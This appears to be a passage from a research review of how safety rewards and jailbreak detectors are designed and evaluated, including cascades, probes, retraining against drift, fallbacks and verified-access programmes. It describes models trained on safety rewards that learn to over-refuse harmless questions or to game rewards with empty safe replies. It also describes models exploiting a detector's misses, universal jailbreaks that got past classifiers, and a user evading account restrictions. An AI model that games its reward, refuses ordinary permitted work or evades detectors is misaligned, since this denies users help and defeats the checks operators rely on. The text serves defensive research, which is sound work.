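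Two other measurements suggest that training created new failures rather than only leaving old ones in place. Answers that the reward scored above the starting model's were judged to be hacking more often than answers overall. The largest model trained with R1 did worse than its starting version on 54.9% of prompts, compared with 26.4% for R2.

Yao and colleagues trained these models with the group-relative method and say its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. If the normalisation divides by each group's standard deviation, it cancels R1's 2:1 preference for refusing, as it would for a guard model. It can't fix the ambiguous row, where the reward wrongly favours refusal. It would make the 1.5-point push towards refusal on those prompts count as much as the 6-point push on risky ones, so an error in a reward's direction can matter more than an error in its size.

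Adding another check to the reward doesn't necessarily reduce hacking. A third version, R3, also rewarded mentions of things visible in the image, which it checked with a keyword search. Its hacking rates were 2 to 3 points higher than R2's at every size, because a model can name objects without using them in its reasoning. On a separate chart-reading task, where a language model did the checking, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This is weak evidence that better checkers help, because the task was different and the same language model supplied the training reward and, apparently, the final judgement.

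### Which error does more damage in a reward?

Two papers on other kinds of training argue that a reward should put precision first, but "positive" has the opposite meaning there. For a reward model, a positive is a good answer, so a false positive is a bad answer that earns a reward. A safety detector looks for harmful answers, so the same error counts as a miss.

| What happens | Reward model's term | Safety detector's term |
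|---|---|---|
| A bad answer earns a reward | False positive | Miss |
| A good answer goes unrewarded | False negative | False alarm |

An argument for precision in rewards is therefore an argument for *recall* in a safety detector that supplies them.

Agrawal and colleagues study models that check mathematical reasoning one step at a time, and they prove a result about picking the best of many answers. Suppose a share p of a model's answers is good, and the checker approves every good answer and also a share a of the bad ones. A program draws N answers and picks one that the checker approves. With a large N there is nearly always an approved answer, so the chance of ending up with a good one is the share of approved answers that are good:

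p / (p + (1 − p)a)

If 20% of answers are good and the checker approves 10% of the bad ones, at most 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or 71%, of the approved answers are good. Drawing more answers would not raise this limit, but halving the checker's error to 5% would raise it to 83%.

A program can make up for the opposite error, rejecting good answers, by drawing more answers. If the checker approves no bad answers but rejects half of the good ones, the chance of ending with a good answer is 65% with ten draws and 99.5% with 50.

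The contrast is less sharp when the checker makes both errors, as real ones do. The limit is then the checker's precision. If the checker approves 10% of bad answers, rejecting half of the good ones lowers the limit from 71% to 56%, and more draws don't raise it. Rejecting good answers is harmless in the long run only if the checker never approves a bad one.

Agrawal and colleagues then trained a checker, PRISM, to compare pairs of steps instead of marking each one separately. On a test of reasoning steps, it approved 47% of wrong steps, down from 69% for the checker it started from, and rejected 13% of correct ones, up from 4%. Using PRISM instead of the original checker as the reward for training a small model raised the model's score on a set of school maths problems from 31.2% to 42.5%. The model also did better on two other tests, but it did slightly worse on two and solved nothing on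 a sixth with either checker. These results are consistent with the argument for precision but don't settle it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, make the case for agents that operate phones and computers. Their system judges whether an agent completed its task, and the agent learns from the verdict. In a simplified model, the agent either succeeds or fails, and the judge rewards a share ρ of successes and a share α of failures. If the agent succeeds with probability P, its average reward is

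Pρ + (1 − P)α = α + (ρ − α)P

Training pushes P up with a strength proportional to ρ − α. Li and colleagues conclude that once a judge recognises most successes, it is worth giving up a little recall for a larger cut in false positives.

Li and colleagues' formula supports a narrower claim. It weights recall (ρ) and the false-positive rate (α) equally, so higher precision helps only when the false-positive rate falls by more than recall does. Adding a stricter reviewer to their system raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and cut recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. The published figures imply that the false-positive rate fell from about 14.6% to 6.3%, so ρ − α rose only from 73.8 to 76.0 points. They tested the reviewer's effect on the judge's accuracy but not on an agent's training.

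A phone agent trained with OS-Themis scored 51.3% on a standard test, compared with 46.1% when trained with ZeroGUI, a rival judge, and 45.3% with no training. But OS-Themis had both higher precision and higher recall than ZeroGUI, so the gain can't be credited to precision alone.

A comparison between ZeroGUI and a third judge, SEAgent, is more informative. SEAgent recognised only 26% of successes, with a precision of 90%, while ZeroGUI recognised 71%, with a precision of 86%. The formula predicts much better training with ZeroGUI, whose ρ − α was 59 points against SEAgent's 23. Yet the smaller agent did 1.7 points better with SEAgent, and the larger agent did 1.7 points better with ZeroGUI. A judge that seldom gives rewards seems to harm training less than the formula predicts, which is some support for putting precision first.

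### Why refusals weaken the argument

A safety detector's misses limit how safe the chosen answers can be, and this part of the theorem carries over well. If 20% of the sampled answers to a jailbreak prompt are acceptable, the limit is 71% acceptable answers for a detector with 90% recall and 83% for one with 95% recall.

The claim that rejecting good answers only slows things down does not carry over from maths to safety training. A harm detector passes a refusal whatever the question was, whereas no single phrase passes a maths checker as the right answer to every problem. If false alarms remove the helpful answers, the program picks a refusal and doesn't need more draws to find an approved answer.

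In an invented example, a model answers a harmless question helpfully 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The detector passes all the refusals.

| Helpful answers the detector flags | Approved answers that are helpful | Approved answers that are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| Half | 82% | 18% |
| Nine in ten | 47% | 53% |

These shares stay the same no matter how many answers the program draws, so false alarms limit how helpful the chosen answers can be, just as misses limit how safe they can be. Both limits apply if the detector is the only source of reward.

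A refusal of a harmless question is a bad answer that still earns a reward, so it counts as a false positive for the reward model. Better harm detection cannot fix this. The developer needs a second reward that penalizes needless refusals, and the remedies below differ mainly in where they add it.

### Paying for helpfulness on harmless prompts

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model only on harmful prompts, with a reward for safe answers. The reward soon reached its maximum, but the answers became much shorter and the model began refusing harmless questions too. The researchers point out that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could get the safety reward by replying that cocktails are sweet, or by writing nothing.

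The TARS method rewards answers to harmful and harmless prompts differently. On harmful prompts, an automated moderation service scores the answer for harm, and any answer below 0.1 gets the full reward. This lets the model try different safe answers, since a careful explanation that scores below 0.1 gets the same reward as a flat refusal. On harmless prompts, including some from OR-Bench that only sound dangerous, a general-purpose reward model scores how well the answer completes the task.

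Splitting the rewards also removes the helpfulness bonus on dangerous prompts, which caused the problem in the earlier invented example. Without it, the harmful style that the detector missed would earn no more reward than a refusal, and its share would stay at about 0.2%.

Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts in a 2,000-prompt training set from 10% to 90%. With a larger share, the model was safer against attack, refused more harmless prompts and reasoned more briefly. The training mix acts as a hidden penalty, as it does for guard models. At these mixtures, TARS gave a better trade-off than the same training without written reasoning or copying a stronger model's answers. Adding the prompts that only sound dangerous reduced refusals further without making the model less safe.

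The final test used a different benchmark from the training prompts, which makes the result more convincing. But both contain short harmless questions with alarming words. A question about the toxicology of a real poison requires the model to judge the content, and the test provides much less evidence about such requests.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, replace the single safety score on harmful prompts with four:

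- whether the reasoning assesses the risk explicitly;
- whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content;
- whether the reasoning and the answer agree;
- whether the answer offers constructive advice as well as refusing what is unsafe.

The fourth rewards the model for more than refusing. Sun and colleagues also train on harmless data and on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming, each with its own reward. When a safety update would make the model worse at the checkable problems, they remove the part that conflicts and keep the rest. In two dimensions, suppose the safety update is (3, −1) and the update that improves reasoning is (0, 1). The −1 would make reasoning worse, so the method changes the safety update to (3, 0).

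They report stronger safety and much lower over-refusal on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. But the correction protects only the abilities that the checkable problems measure. A safety update could preserve the model's skill at algebra and still teach it to refuse harmless questions about explosives. Preventing that depends on the harmless prompts in the training data and how the model is rewarded on them.

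### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) take nearly the opposite view of reasoning, arguing that a model has to think through the dangerous reading of a request to tell it apart from the harmless one. When they gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models, the models rarely considered a harmful reading in their reasoning. When the models did, their final answers usually became harmful as well.

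Their model, SEAR, receives two opposed rewards on harmful prompts. The reasoning earns up to 0.3 for *being* harmful, and the final answer earns up to 1 for being safe. Harmless prompts have a separate reward for helpfulness. Two simpler versions failed:

- **One combined reward for the whole text.** Safe answers reached their maximum reward early, so the harmfulness of the reasoning was all that was left to improve, and it kept rising. It spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful.
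- **The same reward, skipping examples whose answers were already fully safe.** The reasoning became less harmful, against the developers' aim, because safe reasoning and safe answers tended to go together in the starting model.

The version that worked applied each reward only to its own part of the text. It scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attack with answering harmless questions. A reward based only on the final answer gave 0.892, the combined reward gave 0.910, and a TARS model almost five times as large scored 0.909.

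The combined measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates, which inflates the scores of unbalanced models. A model that resisted every attack and refused every harmless question would score 0.71. A gain of 0.02 could therefore come from more safety, more helpfulness or a less even balance, and an operator would need to see both rates to know which. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs to get a stable result, though they did the same for the versions used for comparison.

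SEAR's approach also conflicts with Sun and colleagues' goal of keeping harmful content out of the reasoning, which can expose dangerous details even when the model refuses in its final answer. If an operator shows users the reasoning or scans it with a detector, a model like SEAR could leak more of these details or trigger more flags. SEAR suits a service that hides the reasoning and judges only the answer.

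### Steering answers away from the detector's boundary

Many services keep filtering a model's answers after training. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) argues that training a model simply to avoid the filter pushes its answers close to the filter's threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes. With a 50% threshold, an answer that the filter rates 49% likely to be harmful gets through, even though such answers are harmful almost half the time.

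They write t for the probability that an answer is harmful, and assume that a shown answer is worth a fixed amount u to the user. Showing it is then worth u − t on average, because harm costs 1. Blocking it is worth −(1 − t)λ, where λ is the cost of blocking a harmless answer. With a threshold of 0.5 and both u and λ set to 1, the values are:

| Probability of harm | Filter's action | Average value |
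|---|---|---|
| 5% | Show | 0.95 |
| 49% | Show | 0.51 |
| 51% | Block | −0.49 |
| 95% | Block | −0.05 |

The value falls as an answer approaches the threshold from the safe side and is lowest just beyond it. Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards answers that the detector can confidently judge as either safe or harmful. They trained four small or mid-sized models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, using a guard model to compute t and a separate reward model to compute u. They also tested a version with the guard alone, and a "prompt-aware" version that encouraged more obviously harmful answers to harmful prompts so that the filter would catch them.

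GPT-4.1 then scored the output of the whole system, including the filter. The first number in each table cell is helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and the second is harmfulness, from 0 to 3.

| Model | Before training | Guard and reward model | Guard only | Prompt-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 1.88 / 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.48 / 0.29 |
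| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.41 / 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.52 / 0.27 |

Training with both rewards made all four models less harmful and left helpfulness about the same or slightly better. With the guard's reward alone, the smallest model ended up refusing almost everything, while the other three did as well as they had with both rewards. A capable model that already answers harmless questions well seems to tolerate a one-sided reward better than a weak model does, but it would be risky to count on that with longer training or a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

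The prompt-aware version made things worse because it trained the models to stop refusing, and the filter could not catch everything they wrote instead. For the largest model, the number of blocked answers in 1,000 test prompts rose from 33 to 305, and harmfulness almost doubled. A developer who relies on a filter to catch what the model no longer refuses needs very high recall, which this guard model did not have.

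There are two reasons to be cautious about the main result. First, Ball and Haupt compared their method with untrained models but not with the practice they criticise, which is training a model simply to avoid the filter. Second, the reward as printed is u + t for answers above the threshold and u − t for those below it. For equal u, an answer the guard is certain is harmful therefore earns one point more than an answer it is certain is safe. The formula for the guard-only version does not have this flaw. If the training code matches the printed formula, some of the fall in harmfulness may come from answers that became easier to block instead of safer.

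### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

R1 and the prompt-aware reward both begin by classifying the prompt. OpenAI's safe-completion training, published in 2025, bases the reward on the answer instead. According to Ball and Haupt, it penalises answers that break the content policy, in proportion to the violation, and rewards helpfulness in answers that comply. They say it made GPT-5 safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful overall.

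For ambiguous prompts, this is a large change from R1. A model trained with R1 has to choose between refusing and answering, and refusing earns more reward. A model scored on its answers can explain the general principle, leave out the dangerous step and still earn most of the reward, so the training doesn't have to determine whether the user was malicious.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on whether the grader evaluates the prompt or the answer. If it wrongly labels the whole prompt risky, the model learns to refuse the question. If it wrongly flags one detail of an answer, the model can learn to omit that detail and answer the rest. The omission is a smaller loss than a refusal, but harder for the user to notice.

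Ball and Haupt note, however, that the method takes no account of the filter the finished model will run behind, and that its training needs a grader that uses more compute than theirs, which relies on a single token from a guard model. Even with a better grader, the model has an incentive to exploit the grader's misses. In the invented example, a harmful style that began at 0.2% of answers grew to 25% because the detector never caught it. A developer who trains on any automated judge's verdicts therefore needs to keep checking that judge's recall on what the model writes during training, preferably with a second judge that plays no part in the reward.

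## Can false alarms be cut without missing more jailbreaks?

An operator who raises a detector's threshold gets fewer false alarms but more misses, as when the invented service with a million exchanges moves from setting B to setting A. The detector still ranks exchanges in the same order, so the operator has only moved along its curve of recall against false-positive rate. To cut false alarms without adding misses, the detector has to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones better, whether it filters traffic or supplies a training reward. It might then reach setting B's 95% recall with 500 false alarms instead of 5,000.

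An outsider needs both error rates, or one of them at a fixed value of the other, to tell a better detector from a looser threshold. Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology fallbacks without a recall figure, so either could explain it. Detectors also can't improve indefinitely by reading prompts alone, because a student and a poisoner may type the same words. Separating them requires other evidence, such as the answer, the model's internal signals or the user's identity.

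### Better training data

After the prototype refused 44% of traffic, Sharma and colleagues rebuilt their detectors with a much longer list of permitted content. A language model writes training examples from the list, so a rule that allows high-school chemistry, for instance, produces harmless examples close to the forbidden ones. They also expanded their data augmentation, which rewrites both harmful and harmless examples in other languages, wordings or jailbreak styles without changing their meaning. A detector trained on harmless questions in strange formats should be less likely to treat a strange format as a sign of harm.

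The new method was tested with two sets of rules. With rules like the prototype's, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. With rules on chemical weapons only, the detectors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The chemical-weapons detectors also cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The narrower target probably explains some of the gap between 1.74% and 0.38 points, because it leaves fewer harmless subjects for a detector to confuse with forbidden ones.

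Sharma and colleagues also reset the thresholds, so part of the fall from 44% could come from trading fewer false alarms for more missed jailbreaks. Two other results suggest that the trade-off itself improved. First, the trained chemical-weapons detectors blocked more jailbreaks and added fewer refusals than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, did under any of three sets of instructions to act as a detector. Second, at a fixed false-positive rate, recall generally rose with the size of the detector, the amount of training data and the number of augmentation methods.

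Better training data helped more in some subjects than in others, and the improved detectors still flagged about a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions. A longer list of permitted content helps mainly with the subjects it includes, so developers have to keep finding harmless questions that the detector flags.

### Exchange detectors and cascades

An exchange detector uses both the prompt and the answer, so it has more evidence than a detector that uses only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs without a new training method. They took the kind of detector they had used on prompts and also ran it on the answer as the model wrote it.

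Attackers who have to disguise an answer more heavily also tend to get a worse one. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces answer quality even less.

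A cascade offsets the exchange detector's extra compute. A small first detector sends the exchanges it flags to a larger one. Its threshold can be very low because a flag alone doesn't cause a refusal. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, compares this to passing a request up to a manager.

In the first version of the cascade, the small detector used about a third as much compute as the large one, which received about a tenth of the traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the large detector on all traffic. In the final version, a probe replaced the small detector. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the large detector, so the total fell to about 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which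 matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The first threshold must be low because the second detector can't catch anything it never receives. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade's recall is 93%. A cascade therefore mainly saves compute. It improves the curve only indirectly, by letting an operator use the saved compute to run a better second detector.

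*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from the security company Alias Robotics, reports a cascade that did worse than its second stage alone. A small model first ran a fast check, which settled the cases it was confident about, and then ran a slower check on the rest. On a public set of jailbreak requests, the slower check alone had a recall of 96.6% and a false-positive rate of 14.3%, compared with 94.4% and 14.8% for the cascade. In a design like this, the fast check's confident mistakes never reach the slower check, so those missed jailbreaks and false alarms add to the slower check's own.

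### Combining a probe with a classifier

In Anthropic's final system the probe also contributes to the verdict. For an escalated exchange, the score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

where both scores are log-odds. As an invented example, a probe score of +2 (an 88% chance of harm) and a classifier score of −4 (2%) give 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or 33%. The classifier's doubt outweighs the probe's suspicion, and the exchange would pass at any threshold above 33%.

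Averaging helps most when the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose that each detector's scores follow a bell curve, with the average for harmful exchanges three standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. Averaging two such detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives these results:

| Detectors | Recall |
|---|---|
| One alone | 46% |
| Two with strongly correlated errors (0.8) | 53% |
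| Two with moderately correlated errors (0.5) | 65% |
| Two with independent errors | 88% |

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier agreed less with each other on jailbreak attempts than two classifiers of different sizes did. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe and classifier together also let fewer attacks through than the two classifiers together, so misses fell without an increase in false alarms.

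Smoothing had a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average score of 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not make a harmless answer look harmful. Combining this with a loss that concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens gave the lowest attack success rate of the versions they tried, again at a fixed refusal rate. Averaging over many more tokens worked less well.

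The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, a weakness the WildChat figure doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how much more often.

### The headline fall from 0.38% to 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The compute column shows how much compute the detectors use relative to the older pair. A serious jailbreak is one that got useful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

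| System | Compute | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange detector | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05% for the new one, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is how much the original system increased refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rules about chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the new system flagged.

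The table's first row is a fairer baseline because it is a later version of the 2025 design. That version already refused only 0.073%, and the new system cuts that rate by about a third. Some of the earlier fall, from 0.38% to 0.073%, may have come from stricter thresholds, since Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat and the 2025 limits were looser.

The first two rows are the best evidence that false alarms and missed jailbreaks can fall together. The exchange detector refused about half as much traffic as the older pair, and testers found serious jailbreaks about half as often. But the two systems protected different models, whose users may ask different things, and the jailbreak counts are small. If the jailbreak rate had not changed, testers would have found two or fewer in the exchange detector's 226,000 queries about one time in five. Testers found eight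 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries against the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

The final system, in the last row, refused about 40% more traffic than the cascade before it, but it used an eighth of the compute and may have allowed fewer jailbreaks.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report precision for any of the four systems. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the final system flags 500 exchanges in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful and it caught 95 of them, its precision would be 19%. If only ten were harmful, its precision could not exceed 2%. Reviewing a sample of the flagged exchanges would have given an estimate of the actual figure.

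The newer designs didn't stop every attacker either. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether these got past only the lightweight first stage or both stages.

### Keeping the detector current

A detector's curve can also get worse even if the detector stays the same, because attackers move on to new methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast this happens, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, and most of the jailbreaks came from an archived website where users shared and voted on them. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

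Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week. In one version, people labelled all the new prompts. In the other, the detector trained on its own labels for them.

| Detector | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

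The retrained detectors caught more jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% than the fixed one did at 1%, so an operator could have had a tenth of the false alarms and missed fewer jailbreaks. Retraining on the detector's own labels worked because jailbreaks in this period changed slowly. New ones usually looked enough like old ones for last week's detector to label them correctly, and the next version learned from them what had changed.

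Retraining a detector on its own labels fails if the first detector isn't good enough. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector couldn't get its false-positive rate down to 0.1%. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was 97.5%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. Retraining less often made this worse. Training only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also hurt performance, even with a month of labels at the start.

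The retrained detector also fails on entirely new attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two families of machine-generated attack that didn't appear in their data. Among the attacks that got harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one family and 14% of the other.

For such cases they built a separate monitor that looks at what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the reusable part of the prompt from the question. It then combines that part with ten other harmful questions and runs them on a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it counts the prompt as a jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% of the successful attacks in one new family and 79% in the other.

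The monitor is poorly suited to blocking. Adding it to the retrained detector raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. If 1,000 of every ten million exchanges are harmful, adding the monitor catches about one more of them and raises about 10,000 more false alarms. It makes more sense to send the monitor's findings to analysts, who can add new kinds of attack to the training data.

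The high recall figures probably overstate how well the method works. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates combined with different harmful questions, so the detector was often tested on templates it had already seen. The study covers single prompts that people wrote to work on any question, and it assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Piet and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows that the detector trains on its own labels and tries to feed it misleading examples.

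### Softer responses to a flag

An operator can also make each false alarm less harmful without changing the error rates, for example by sending flagged requests to a weaker model so that the user still gets an answer. Under the expected-cost rule, less harmful false alarms justify a lower threshold.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 refusals and, for a harmless user, a fallback is a twentieth as bad as a refusal. A miss is then as bad as 20,000 fallbacks, and the best setting in the invented service moves from B to C. False alarms rise from 5,000 to 50,000, but their total harm falls from the equivalent of 5,000 refusals to 2,500, and misses fall from five to one. Complaints could increase even though users as a whole are better off.

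The calculation assumes that the weaker model gives attackers no useful help and gives honest users most of what they wanted. Anthropic has published figures relevant to the second assumption. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and they scored 55.8% and 60.9% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0. Weaker models handled the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The five-point gap is a rough measure of how much the tighter safeguards reduce performance, though random variation between runs may account for part of it, and Anthropic may consider some of the interventions correct. On a test of computer use, any task that triggered the safeguards scored zero. Fallback is therefore much less disruptive in a conversation than in a long automated task that can't continue after the switch.

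An operator can also apply a fallback to a whole account. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. It also describes a user who tried to reach less restricted models through disguised connections after Claude refused a request. A weaker model needs safeguards suited to its own abilities because blocked attackers will try it next.

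### Different thresholds for verified users

Verifying who users are gives an operator evidence that no detector can find in the text. Suppose an operator considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so it blocks any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Suppose also that one in 100 members of the public who ask for code that exploits a known flaw means harm, compared with one in 50,000 vetted security testers who ask. The operator should block the request from a member of the public and allow it from a tester, even if the words are identical.

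The detector would need about 500 times as much evidence of harm, in terms of odds, to justify blocking the tester. This means a higher threshold for a group with a lower base rate. False alarms also do more harm to professionals, who encounter them every day, which raises their threshold further.

Anthropic offers this kind of access in two fields. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers:

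| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Identity check and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in testing and building exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of testing work, staff background checks and stricter account security |
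| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |

Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Most participants must let Anthropic keep their data so it can check for misuse, but organisations with an existing exemption don't have to.

The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, loosens the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place. That makes sense, because vetting a biologist reveals little about whether they would misuse help with a cyberattack. Vetted organisations can use *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version of Anthropic's less restricted model, through these programmes.

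OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected life-science institutions. It reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use, and lets its models answer in more detail on dual-use subjects. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. It also runs Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, a blogger who enrolled in that programme before applying to Anthropic's cyber programme, describes the two as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

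Looser thresholds attract the people the programme is meant to exclude, so the share of verified users' requests that are harmful won't stay low by itself. Suppose a programme has 10,000 accounts that each send 100 sensitive requests, and half of each impostor's requests are harmful. With 20 impostors, 1,000 of the million requests are harmful, which is the 0.1% at which the operator should start blocking. The looser setting is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than about one account in 500 is used by an impostor or someone with a stolen login. This explains why the cyber programme requires short-lived access keys and strong login checks as well as proof of identity.

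Identity checks also can't establish what a real professional intends. Leong describes scientists and state-backed research groups that used Claude for potentially dangerous biology between late 2025 and mid-2026. One user, affiliated with a military research institute, wanted help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant harm. It acted because they were doing sensitive work while trying to hide their locations and activities. Neither article describes these users as members of a verification programme, but some had affiliations that such a programme might accept. An operator therefore has to keep monitoring accounts after approving them.

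Verification leaves many harmless users no better off. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from permitted work. It aims to decide on applications in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Independent researchers can't apply for the upper two tiers. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to a set of US organisations, so a hospital's security team outside the US could at most get looser cyber safeguards on certain Opus and Sonnet models.
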